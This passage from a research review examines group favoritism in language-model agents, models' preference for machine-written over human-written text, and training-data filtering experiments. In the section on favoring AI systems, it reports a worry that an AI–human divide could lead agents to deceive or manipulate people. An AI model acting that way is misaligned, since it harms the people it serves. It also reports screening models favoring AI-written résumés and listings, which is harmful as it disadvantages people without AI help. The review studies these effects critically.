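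Li, Liu and Feng also report, in *From Single to Societal* (2026), that personas bias which agents other agents trust. Prama and colleagues (2025) found persona effects too, and tested a remedy. But all of these identities carry information beyond group membership. A party has policies and a profession has expertise, so a model can draw on what it has learned about them without favoring its own group.

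### Groups with arbitrary names

The minimal-group experiment removes that content. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) put 20 agents into two groups with invented names, Kappa and Tilon. Each agent was a copy of a model that acted repeatedly in a simulation. On each of 500 turns, one agent decided how to treat another that the program picked at random. It could compliment the other agent, cooperate, offer an alliance, criticize, gossip or stay neutral. Each action changed a trust score, which started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

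Lee ran the simulation with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. With every model, agents ended up trusting their own group more when the prompts showed the other agent's group, by 0.014 (OLMo-2) to 0.100 (Qwen3). They trusted both groups about equally when the prompts hid it. Lee sees a parallel with people, for whom a group matters when the situation brings it to mind.

But the prompts also showed agents their current trust scores, and a kind act raised trust on both sides. A slight preference on turn 3 could therefore influence choices on turn 300. By the end, the effect of the group name can't be separated from the effect of past treatment. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) makes this criticism of Lee and of *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study of allocation between agents and humans.

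### When giving costs points

Chen's own experiments are the best evidence for the role-and-norm view. Each society usually had eight agents, named A1 to A8, in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. A log recorded who gave what to whom.

Afterwards, each agent made a series of single decisions about two candidates, one from each group. Every decision was a separate call to the model, so none could influence the next. Chen varied one thing at a time, such as whether the prompt showed the group names or included the log. Favoritism, $F$, is the number of points for the in-group candidate minus the number for the out-group candidate, so it runs from −10 to 10. Two differences matter most:

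$$\text{label effect} = F(\text{names, no log}) - F(\text{no names, no log})$$

$$\text{history effect} = F(\text{names and log}) - F(\text{names, no log})$$

The task had two versions. In the costless version, an agent had to give all ten points away, and the prompt included the line "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." In the costly version, the agent could keep points for itself. According to Chen, every earlier minimal-group study of language models used a costless task. Tajfel's original task was also costless in this sense.

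Chen ran both versions on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models from Anthropic. These are some of the results:

| Model | Costless task: label effect | Costless task: history effect | Costly task: label effect | Costly task: history effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
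| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

In the costless task, GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly everything to its own side when shown only a group name, so history could add almost nothing to the favoritism. In the costly task, the label effect fell to 2.25 and the history effect rose to 7.75. For all twelve OpenAI models with a label effect above 3 points in the costless task, that effect was about 2 to 7 points smaller in the costly one.

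Chen also changed the prompt one phrase at a time. Deleting the words "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to 25%, and adding the option to keep points cut it to zero. For models at least, this is good evidence that Tajfel's critics were partly right that the labels act as a hint. When a model playing a member of Blue has a free choice between a Blue and a Gold agent, favoring Blue is the obvious way to play the role.

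However, the fall in the label effect is less dramatic than it looks, because agents gave away fewer points in the costly task. An agent that keeps eight points and gives two to its own side has a favoritism score of 2, while an agent that gives its own side all ten has a score of 10, though neither gives the out-group anything. In the test of phrases, agents that could keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6, so roughly 4.3 of the six points they gave away, or 72%, went to the in-group. Chen incorrectly describes this as an almost even division.

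The history effect has the same problem in reverse. Without a log, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points. With a log, all models except Astra and GPT-4.1 nano kept at most 2.8, leaving more to give to either side. Some of the history effect is therefore generosity learned from the log.

The costs are also only nominal, since a model can't spend its points. A model that keeps them may be following another role, that of a self-interested player. The costly task is still the better test, because it lets a model keep the points instead of favoring a group.

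### What the history effect consists of

The history effect grew with the number of rounds, up to a ceiling that varied by model. GPT-5.6 Terra reached its ceiling after two rounds, while the effect in GPT-4.1 was still growing after ten. The effect also extended to newcomers who had not yet dealt with anyone. When one from each group was announced in the log, GPT-4.1 mini's extra favoritism toward its own group's newcomer was 3.49 points, nearly as large as for familiar agents.

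Favoritism also survived when Chen hid the group names but left the log in place. An agent that has read in the log that A3 is Blue can still use this when the question omits the word "Blue", so the persistence is not necessarily a sign of lasting group bias, although earlier work took it as one. In the alias control, Chen gave the two candidates new random handles so the agent could not match them to the log. With both names and labels gone, favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5. But when the prompt showed the labels, new handles made little or no difference on most models. An agent thus needs either a familiar name or a group label to decide whom to favor.

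This shows that the earlier reading was mistaken, but it is weak evidence against attachment. Even a devoted football fan can't favor fellow fans if nobody wears the club's colors. Lee's hidden labels are weak evidence for the same reason, and so is a test in which Lei and colleagues hid the peers' personas and the bias nearly disappeared. All three results show that models, like people, need a cue to recognize their group.

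### Scripted histories

A better test is to keep the groups the same and change how their members behave, which Chen did by replacing the real logs with invented ones. In the first script below, each group favored itself, as usually happened in real play. In the second, everyone split the points evenly. In the third, the agent's own group favored the other group. In the fourth, the groups favored themselves, but the in-group candidate had been stingy to the agent in every round and the out-group candidate had been generous. The numbers are favoritism scores in the costly task, with the group labels hidden.

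| Model | Groups favor themselves | Even splits | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
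| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After even splits, favoritism was between 0 and 1.6 in all eighteen models, and after the third script it was negative in all of them. Differences in generosity can't explain this, because giving away more points does not change which side gets the larger share.

Comparing the first and third scripts also tests whether a model is attached to its own group. A standing preference for that group should increase the size of the first score and reduce the size of the third, so the first should be clearly larger. In GPT-4.1 the two are nearly equal in size, at 6.42 and −6.44. They differ in size by less than 1.3 points in all fifteen OpenAI models, and in several, including Astra, the third is larger. This symmetry makes a strong loyalty to one's own group unlikely. A weak preference is still possible, since a few models kept more than a point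 of favoritism even after ten rounds of even splits.

Chen calls the mechanism conformity to observed group behavior, but reciprocity could produce much of the same pattern. When each group favors itself, an agent receives more from its own group, so it may just be giving more to the agents that gave more to it. That would resemble Yamagishi's account of favoritism in people.

Two of Chen's other scripts help separate the explanations. In one, the log contained only the agent's own past allocations, so there were no favors to repay. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models still favored the in-group by at least 4.5 points. This supports the idea that models continue a pattern they observe, but here the pattern was the agent's own behavior, not the group's. In the other script, the log contained only what everyone else had done, and most models again strongly favored their group. "Conformity"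 here seems to cover at least two habits, repeating one's own past behavior and imitating others.

### A member's record against the group's

The last column of the table covers cases where what an agent knows about two individuals conflicts with what it knows about their groups. Eleven OpenAI models gave the generous outsider more points than the stingy insider. The four smallest models still favored the insider. Chen concludes that individual reputation overrides group membership when a model can keep track of reputation.

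For models of middling ability, a visible group name can still outweigh ten rounds of personal experience. When Chen showed the group names in this test, GPT-4.1 went from −1.6 to 0.5 and GPT-4o from −1.3 to 1.4, so both ended up slightly favoring the agent who had treated them badly.

### Models that do not take sides on their own

GPT-6 Astra split the points 5/5 in 590 of its 592 replies after real play, but it favored its own group by 5.6 points when the scripted log showed groups favoring themselves. The figure was 5.0 when the log showed only other agents' choices and 0.2 when it showed only Astra's own. Chen's explanation for the even splits is that societies of Astra agents start with them, see them in the log and continue them. Chen calls Astra a "pure conformist", but that doesn't account for the first round, when Astra split the points evenly with no earlier choices to follow.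 Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed a similar pattern.

Claude Opus 5.5 is an exception to the claim that models simply do what they have watched their group do. It copied its group when the group was generous to outsiders (−3.23) but hardly at all when the group favored itself (0.83). Opus 5.5 therefore seems to have a standing disposition, which Chen describes as a built-in reluctance to favor its own side.

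The results for Astra also show that norms in real play have a starting point. For the other models, the log that drives the history effect records the agents' own choices, and in the first round the agents had only the group names to go on. A modest label effect can therefore create a norm that later rounds copy and strengthen, so even a small effect on single decisions may determine which norm a society ends up with. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), also found that agents can settle on shared conventions through interaction alone.

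### Betrayal, threat and changing groups

Chen next tested the account's predictions in new situations. In one, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along. Agents then rated how strongly they identified with each group. On all fifteen OpenAI models, they now identified more with the other group than with their own. On twelve of those models, they also gave much less to members of their own group who had played no direct part.

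A public reprimand of the culprits by the rest of the group repaired the damage best. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal, GPT-5.6 Terra's favoritism was 2.3 points without repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the culprits returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. This fits the account well, because a reprimand shows what the group regards as normal.

Attacks by the other group had no consistent effect on favoritism. Afterwards, GPT-4o favored its own group more (by 2.4 points) and GPT-5.1 favored its own group less (by 2.0). Based on Brewer's evidence on threat, we might expect a loyal model to favor its group more after an attack.

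One of Chen's predictions was that agents would treat the whole group better if a prizewinner shared the prize with the group, but they treated only the winner better. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm from repeated behavior and not from a single act. This is plausible, but Chen offered the explanation after seeing the result.

The results on changing groups are mixed evidence for loyalty. Chen formed three groups with unequal wealth and offered each agent a free move. On eight models no agent accepted, and on six more at most 10% did. Even agents in the poorest group stayed, most often because, they said, its members had returned their support. But when a richer group invited them, 93% of GPT-4o's agents and all of GPT-4o mini's left, while agents on several of the strongest models almost never did.

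The agents' behavior after a move is more informative. Each agent divided points between two strangers, one from its old group and one from its new group. On 14 of 15 models, the agents favored the new group, by 9.8 points in Terra's case. But Terra's agents mostly said they still preferred the old group. If the points are a better guide than the agents' statements, allegiance toward strangers changes as soon as the group label does. Some models kept rewarding familiar members of the old group who had been good to them, which is more gratitude to individuals than loyalty to a group.

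### How secure these results are

Chen's paper is a single-author preprint. It reports 3.3 million model calls, but agents in the same society share a history, so the unit of evidence is the society, and each result is based on only four to eight societies. The main effects are still large enough to detect in samples this small. For example, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect is 3.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.95 to 4.59.

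Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect vanished (from 3.77 to −0.10), and GPT-4o's fell from 2.45 to 0.58. On nine stronger models the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings, and Chen makes the full claim only for those nine. Fifteen of the eighteen models also come from one company, and Chen ran only some of the tests on the Claude models.

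Another recent study suggests that the group label alone plays a larger role. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with one right answer and showed them the answers of seven peers, all giving the same wrong answer. Without any mention of groups, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. In the minimal-group version, the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and marked each peer as Blue or Green, with no record of past behavior. The models then adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from their own group and 4.2% of the time when it came from the other group.

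Color alone made an almost fourfold difference. A dissenter with the right answer could make the models more likely to conform. Averaged over three kinds of groups, the models followed a wrong in-group majority 16.7% of the time, and 21.4% when someone from the out-group gave the correct answer.

The two studies are closer than they seem. Chen also found that a label effect of about 2 points remained in the costly task. And when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the minimal-group rates moved much closer together, to 8.0% and 4.8%. This suggests that the label mostly affects quick answers, which would fit the idea that models take on a role and drop it once they have something else to consider. Still, models can lose accuracy by following their group in this task, and they did so without having seen the group do anything. Chen's claim that the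 label has little effect by itself is better supported for dividing points than for judging whom to believe.

### Whether conformity is itself learned from human text

The absorption view could still be right even if all of Chen's results hold, because models may have learned to copy group norms from their training. Human writing is full of people who do as their group does, and training on next-token prediction also rewards continuing a pattern. After ten rounds in which Blue agents favored Blue, the most predictable next line is one in which they do so again.

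Chen does answer a narrower version of this objection, that models merely repeat the results of published minimal-group experiments from their training data. A model repeating Tajfel's results would favor its own group whatever the log contained, even if the log showed that group favoring the other one. But people imitate their groups too, including groups that are generous to outsiders, so models could still have learned a general habit of conformity from human text.

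This narrows the disagreement to what models have learned. The pronoun tests suggest that models default to warmer language about "us" when a prompt contains almost nothing else. Chen's scripts suggest that models tend to follow a group's behavior when the prompt shows it, and that this habit can override any such default. A model can have both, and the default may explain the label effect in the first round of play. Chen tested only fully tuned models, so the experiments cannot show whether the habit came from the original training text or from later training to follow instructions.

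## The view that models may come to favor AI systems

In Chen's societies, as in the persona studies, the prompt assigned each model to a group. A third view concerns the group a model might treat as its own without being assigned to it. If that group is AI systems in general, people are the out-group.

### From "us" to AI systems

The argument starts from the absorption view, which holds that models learn from human text to favor "us" over "them". Hu and colleagues found this favoritism in nearly all base models. Developers then train chatbots to describe themselves as AI. If the favoritism extends to whatever group a model describes as its own, chatbots may come to favor AI systems as human writers favor their own nations and football clubs.

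In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang and colleagues argue that group bias depends on a boundary between groups, not on any particular attribute, so it could also arise between AI agents and humans. They worry that this division could make it seem acceptable for an agent to pursue its goals at people's expense, for example by deceiving or manipulating them.

The step about self-description is the weakest. A model that answers "I am an AI" has learned the right answer to a question about itself. That doesn't mean it uses "we" for AI systems when it writes about something else. The same chatbot may use "we" for humans, for example when explaining how "we" evolved from apes.

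The same starting point also supports the opposite prediction. People wrote most of the text that models learn from, and when they contrast "us" with machines, "us" means humans. They write that AI will take our jobs, or that a robot can't feel what we feel. A model that inherited this bias unchanged would favor humans over AI systems. To favor AI systems, it would also have to treat itself and other AI systems as "us" and humans as "them".

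Both predictions assume an inherited bias, so more evidence of one can't show which prediction is right. They differ on who a model counts as "us", which the pronoun tests don't measure. Tests that tell models who is human have had mixed results. Agents in Wang and colleagues' study stopped favoring their own group when told that the other group was human. However, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that newer models rated an algorithm above a human expert more often than 2024 models had.

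### Two descriptions of the same item

The best-known evidence for the third view comes from *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which adapted a design from research on job discrimination. In the Swedish study it took as its model, employers received identical applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names, so any difference in the response had to come from the name. *AI–AI bias* kept the item on offer the same and varied whether a person or a language model had described it. The experiment never mentioned authorship, so the prose was the only clue to who had written each description.

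They used three sets of items:

| Items | Human description | What the model had to work from | What the choosing model had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 products | Listing on a shopping website | Title and a list of features | Which product to recommend |
| 100 scientific papers | The paper's own abstract | The rest of the paper | Which paper to include in a literature review |
| 250 films | Plot summary from Wikipedia | Title and year | Which film to recommend for purchase |

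GPT-4 extracted the feature lists from the human descriptions, leaving out the sales prose. The researchers set a word limit for abstracts because the models otherwise wrote two to three times as much as the human authors. The film summaries are less well matched than the other texts because a model given only a title and a year has to write from memory and may include different parts of the plot.

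The researchers tested five models, all from 2024 or earlier: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model wrote a description of every item, then chose between the human description and the machine-written ones, including its own. This gives 25 combinations of writer and chooser for each set of items. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the wording of the product prompt. The prompt said that a client wanted a decision and that the model had to pick one product even if the options were more or less functionally identical. The researchers used a second query to extract the choice from each answer and dropped answers that made no clear choice.

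Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results from the researchers' public files. Averaged over the 25 combinations, models chose the item with the machine-written description 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films. (The files contain 93 papers, not 100.) The preference was strongest for products described by GPT-4, which each of the five models chose 77% to 95% of the time.

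People made the same choices for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

| Machine-written text | People who chose it | Models that chose it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| GPT-4, papers | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% | −1 |

### What the human judges can rule out

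If machine-written descriptions are better, preferring them isn't a bias. Laurito and colleagues reasoned that a real advantage, such as clearer information, should appeal to human readers too. They therefore treat how often people chose the machine-written descriptions as a plausible upper limit on what quality can explain, and count only the models' excess over it as AI–AI bias. The people did not know which descriptions were machine-written.

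The comparison is convincing for products, because people preferred the human-written descriptions while the models strongly preferred GPT-4's. For papers and films, people also leaned toward GPT-4's text, so quality could explain much of the models' preference.

The human figures come from very few people. Laurito and colleagues hired 13 research assistants through an online job board, and only six of them judged each set of items. In the preprint, the assistants made 214 choices about GPT-4's product descriptions, but six people's choices are weak evidence of how other people would choose. If all six judged equally many pairs and one had picked GPT-4's text every time instead of at the average rate, the human average for films would rise by about 7 points, more than half of the 12-point gap. The average for products would rise by about 11 points, still leaving a gap of more than 40.

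People could answer that they had no preference, and the preprint counts these answers as failures to choose the machine-written text. On GPT-4's abstracts, people chose the machine version 167 times, chose the human version 88 times, and had no preference 24 times, which the preprint reports as 60%. Without the "no preference" answers, it would be 65%. That is the fairer comparison with the models' figures, which leave out answers without a clear choice. If the published figures follow the same rule as the preprint's, the real gap for abstracts is about five points smaller than the table suggests.

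Human judges also can't rule out advantages that people overlook. In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues concede that models may be "superhuman" shoppers, though they think a bias is more likely. They also call the result for papers inconclusive there, partly because an abstract is a sample of the paper's writing, so a well-written abstract is a legitimate reason to choose the paper. In the published version, which adds films and texts written by three more models, they claim strong evidence of bias overall but describe the human test as small and preliminary. The claim is well supported for products, but establishing it for papers and films would take many more human judges.

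### The order of the options

Language models often favor whichever option comes first, or sometimes second, regardless of content. In Laurito and colleagues' tests with descriptions written by GPT-4, Llama chose the first product and GPT-4 chose the first film 73% of the time. Qwen chose the first paper only 40% of the time.

The researchers therefore showed each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A model that always takes the first option then picks the machine-written text exactly half the time. Order can't produce a preference for machine-written text under this design, but it can hide one. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first option in 80% of cases and, in the other 20%, picks the machine-written text nine times out of ten. Its overall rate is

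$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58,$$

so a strong preference looks like a weak one.

In Żatuchin's analysis, the order of the options decided the choice for 40% of the items in the median run, among the 27 test runs with position information. Llama chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time among products where it gave the same answer in both orders. The 83% figure isn't a clean estimate of the model's true preference, because it leaves out the pairs on which the model was most easily swayed. Still, the published percentages probably understate the preference of some models.

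Żatuchin reports that GPT-3.5 failed to make a valid choice in more than a fifth of its film trials, which is another reason to put less weight on the film results.

### The harm to people without AI help

Laurito and colleagues foresee two ways this preference could hurt people. In the nearer scenario, companies and institutions use AI assistants to sort through large numbers of offers, applications and papers. The assistants favor texts written with the help of a leading model, so people have to pay for such a model just to get a fair hearing. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax". People who can't or won't pay it lose opportunities. How much paying helps may also depend on which model a person can afford, since GPT-4's product descriptions beat the human ones 89% of the time and GPT-3.5's only 66%.

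In the second, more speculative scenario, AI agents buy and sell on their own account, and the best models are available only to those agents or to the companies that own them. The agents then deal more and more with each other. People's losses build up because those who miss out on income have less capital to invest and fewer useful contacts. Their weaker record can then become a statistically valid reason to avoid them.

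Competition might correct this bias. Laurito and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who showed that biased employers lose influence over time in a perfectly competitive market. They also cite later models in which market frictions let discrimination persist. Becker's mechanism also depends on some unbiased buyers who profit from the others' mistakes, and there may be few such buyers if most rely on assistants with the same preference.

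Neither scenario requires any loyalty to AI systems. A job applicant who has a chatbot rewrite a letter gets the same advantage as an AI agent that writes its own, so the bias depends on the kind of text rather than who submits it. An applicant in the Swedish study could escape discrimination only by hiding who he was. This bias is easier to avoid for people with access to a good model, but not for anyone without one.

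Hiring is an obvious place for a gate tax to arise. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models screening job applicants favor résumés that resemble the models' own output. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) reports a self-preference bias against human-written résumés of 68% to 88% in commercial and open models, after controlling for content quality. Unlike the product experiment, this study found that models also preferred résumés they had written to those written by other models, so an applicant might need to know which model the employer uses.

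### Yu's letter and the reply

Two months after the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the study by Laurito and colleagues, it printed a letter by Yu (2025), *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, which praises the study but questions its interpretation. Yu argues that because no prompt told the models who had written each text, they may have responded to surface features of style rather than to AI authorship. He calls this "style-based overfitting", as opposed to true group bias. He also suspects that some of the human texts were less polished, especially if amateurs wrote them, and proposes a comparison with expert writing. He suggests that a preference for effective communication may reflect efficiency rather than prejudice. In that case, it isn't clear whether developers should correct the models or give more people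 access to AI help.

Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, first answer the point about quality. The product descriptions and abstracts came from real listings and papers, which they say are typically written by experts, since sellers often hire professionals and academics put great effort into their abstracts. This general claim doesn't show who wrote these 109 listings. Their better argument is that the human assistants preferred the human-written product descriptions, which would be odd if amateurs had written them badly.

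They use the same comparison to answer the point about efficiency. A description is effective if it works on its readers, and these descriptions worked better on models than on people. They argue that calling this efficiency just restates the risk they set out to study, that AI systems communicate with other AI systems more successfully than humans can.

However, the reply concedes most of the points about identity that matter for the third view. Kulveit and colleagues say they offer identity mainly as a useful way to understand the design and its implications. They accept that the models may be showing a halo effect, in which the familiar AI style makes whatever it describes seem better. They add that this would still be a mistake, because prose style is poor evidence of a product's quality, and that it would harm people just as much.

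That is a good defense of the study as a warning about AI assistants, but a halo effect doesn't require a model to know that an AI wrote the text, let alone to count itself as an AI. Żatuchin describes the preference as a shared taste. It could also come from a preference for wording that is easy for a model to predict. Laurito and colleagues raise the possibility that human prose sometimes carries signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, and that models react to those signs with ordinary social prejudice. Machine prose would then benefit from having fewer of these signs, and models that were biased against some groups of people would appear to be biased against humans in general.

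### Tests on newer models

The closest tests on newer models use other kinds of text, and their results disagree. Some involve peer review, where language models now often help with both the papers and the reviews. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models reviewed research papers by humans and by other models. The machine-written papers won 66% of the paired comparisons, and the human papers won 26%. The reviewers accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones. These figures alone don't show whether the gap comes from bias or from a difference in quality.

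*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examines real reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers who had used a language model scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and papers written with a model's help 0.63 points higher. The larger gap for AI-assisted papers could reflect favoritism, but these are raw averages, and the same pattern would appear if those papers were weaker and AI-assisted reviewers were lenient toward weak papers of any kind.

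Fiction gives a cleaner comparison because people judged the same texts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human judges found little difference in quality between stories by people and by models, scoring the machine-written ones significantly higher on only two of eleven dimensions, authenticity and elaboration. A language model used as a judge gave every machine-written story a perfect score on several dimensions, including originality. The gap between the human and model scores fits Laurito and colleagues' definition of AI–AI bias, but the model judge gave top marks so often that its scores did not distinguish one model's stories from another's.

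Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found no such bias with a different task. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose the version that better matched the named style. The models included some from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. Without authorship labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time and people chose it 55.3% of the time. By Laurito and colleagues' measure, the bias would be about six points in favor of the human text.

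A second experiment used texts by 14 models, with the same 14 models as judges. They chose the machine-written version 54.5% of the time, a slight preference, but there were no human judges for comparison. Together, the two results show that a preference for machine-written text isn't a general feature of language models, as it should be if they favored AI authors whenever they could recognize them from the prose. The results don't refute the product experiment, because Queneau is a far better writer than the average product seller, some models may have recognized his famous book from their training data, and matching a style is a different task from choosing a product.

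When Haverals and Martin added labels, the models' preferences shifted toward whichever version was labeled as human, and they shifted more than people's did. The prediction that models inherit a human in-group identity fits this result better than the prediction that they favor AI.

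## Whether training text causes the bias, and what filtering achieves

The absorption view and the argument about loyalty to AI both assume that models get their group bias from training text. To test this, researchers change the text and measure the bias again. Hu and colleagues did this in Study 2 by giving finished models extra training. More recently, others have changed the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

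### Extra training on partisan tweets

Hu and colleagues could not afford to train models from scratch on text without group bias, so they started with twelve existing ones: four sizes each of GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ (an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM). They trained each model further on tweets by US Republicans and, separately, on tweets by US Democrats, for one pass through the tweets. This was in effect a short extra round of pretraining, because the models learned by next-token prediction, without labels or ratings. The researchers then gave the models the bare prompts "We are" and "They are" and scored the resulting sentences as in Study 1.

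Every model became more biased on both measures. In Hu and colleagues' pooled results, the odds ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 for solidarity and from 1.83 to 6.50 for hostility. After training on Republican tweets, the smallest GPT-2 generated text about "the evil Democrats who have failed America".

A rise in solidarity sounds like more praise for "us", but the models did not praise "us" any more than before. Hu and colleagues also ran a regression on the sentences from before and after the extra training. It implies that the odds of a "We are" sentence being positive stayed almost the same (multiplied by 1.02), while the odds for a "They are" sentence fell to 0.41 of their earlier value. The odds of a negative sentence roughly doubled for "We are" and rose about sevenfold for "They are". Applying these changes to the twelve models' original shares gives a rough estimate of what they wrote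 afterwards:

| | Before | After (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| "We are": positive | 47% | 47% |
| "We are": negative | 11% | 21% |
| "They are": positive | 32% | 16% |
| "They are": negative | 19% | 62% |

Solidarity thus rose because the models wrote fewer positive sentences about "them". In Hu and colleagues' regression, only the "They are" sentences became less likely to be positive, although they write that all sentences did. They are right that the training affected hostility most.

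Since these are the same models before and after, the extra training must have caused the change, but which feature of the tweets was responsible is less clear. The study included no models trained on non-political tweets for comparison, so some of the effect may come from the general tone of Twitter. The extra training also changed what "they" usually refers to, from a mix of people and things to the other party.

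The result is also compatible with the view that models play roles. On this view, training a model on Republican tweets has the same effect as giving it a Republican persona in a prompt, except that the effect is permanent rather than limited to one conversation. Study 2 therefore shows that training text can widen the gap between "us" and "them", but not whether the models acquired an attitude or only learned to imitate people who hold it.

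### Removing warm and hostile sentences

If partisan text adds bias, removing its most biased sentences should reduce the effect. Hu and colleagues tested this on only the smallest GPT-2 model because all the models had responded similarly to the tweets.

They first split the tweets into sentences and labeled a sentence "we" or "they" if it contained a word listed under that category in the LIWC dictionary, a standard tool for sorting words into categories. VADER, a program that scores tone with a dictionary of emotional words, then rated each of these sentences from −1 to 1. Scores above 0.05 counted as positive and those below −0.05 as negative. The researchers could then remove warm sentences about the in-group (positive "we" sentences), hostile sentences about the out-group (negative "they" sentences), or both.

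They trained GPT-2 on seven versions of the tweets. One version was complete. Three removed half of the warm sentences, half of the hostile sentences, or half of each. The other three removed all of the warm sentences, all of the hostile sentences, or all of both.

Training on all the tweets sharply increased both the solidarity and hostility biases, especially with the Republican tweets. Keeping half of the warm or half of the hostile sentences made little difference. Removing all the warm or all the hostile sentences reduced both biases further. Removing all of both kinds left the biases similar to or lower than those of the original GPT-2, which had odds ratios of 2.53 for solidarity and 2.34 for hostility. The solidarity odds ratio fell almost to 1.

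The filter misses some hostile text and removes some that is not hostile. It keeps "Democrats are ruining this country" because the sentence contains no "they" word, so a model can still learn hostility from the filtered tweets. It would probably remove "They lost their homes in the fire", which expresses sympathy but contains words that VADER counts as negative.

A second weakness is that removing sentences also shortens the training. A model trained on fewer tweets changes less from the original GPT-2, whatever the content of the missing sentences. The researchers could have checked for this by removing the same number of sentences at random, but they didn't do so in any of the seven versions. Shorter training could bring solidarity back toward the original 2.53 but not down to about 1, so the choice of sentences must have mattered too.

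### How much of the fall in hostility is arithmetic

Training on fewer hostile sentences makes a model less hostile, as expected. Removing warm sentences about "us" is also reported to lower hostility toward "them". This is more interesting because it suggests that pride in one's own group feeds contempt for others, which Brewer's evidence on people mostly contradicts. But the hostility score is a ratio of "they" to "we", so it can fall without any change in what a model writes about "them".

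A calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that a set of tweets has 100 "we" sentences, of which 50 are positive, 30 neutral and 20 negative, and 100 "they" sentences, of which 25 are positive, 35 neutral and 40 negative. The odds of a negative sentence are 40/60 for "they" and 20/80 for "we", so the hostility ratio is

$$\frac{40/60}{20/80} = 2.67.$$

Now delete the 50 positive "we" sentences. Only 50 "we" sentences are left, of which 20 are negative, and the ratio becomes

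$$\frac{40/60}{20/30} = 1.0.$$

All 40 negative sentences about "them" are still there, even though this measure now shows no hostility. A model that copied these proportions exactly would produce negative sentences about "them" as often as before. It would score zero hostility only because it had become equally negative about "us".

The same thing happens in reverse, as the third row of this table of invented numbers shows:

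| Sentences deleted | Solidarity ratio | Hostility ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.67 |
| All positive "we" sentences | 0 | 1.0 |
| All negative "they" sentences | 1.4 | 0 |
| Half of the positive "we" sentences | 1.5 | 1.83 |

Deleting the negative "they" sentences cuts solidarity by more than half, although "we" sentences are just as warm as before.

In the last row, deleting half of the warm sentences halves solidarity, but when Hu and colleagues did this in the real experiment, bias fell only slightly. GPT-2 may have retained some patterns from its earlier training. Another reason may be that they used VADER to select the sentences to remove but RoBERTa to score the results, and the two programs sometimes rate the same sentence differently.

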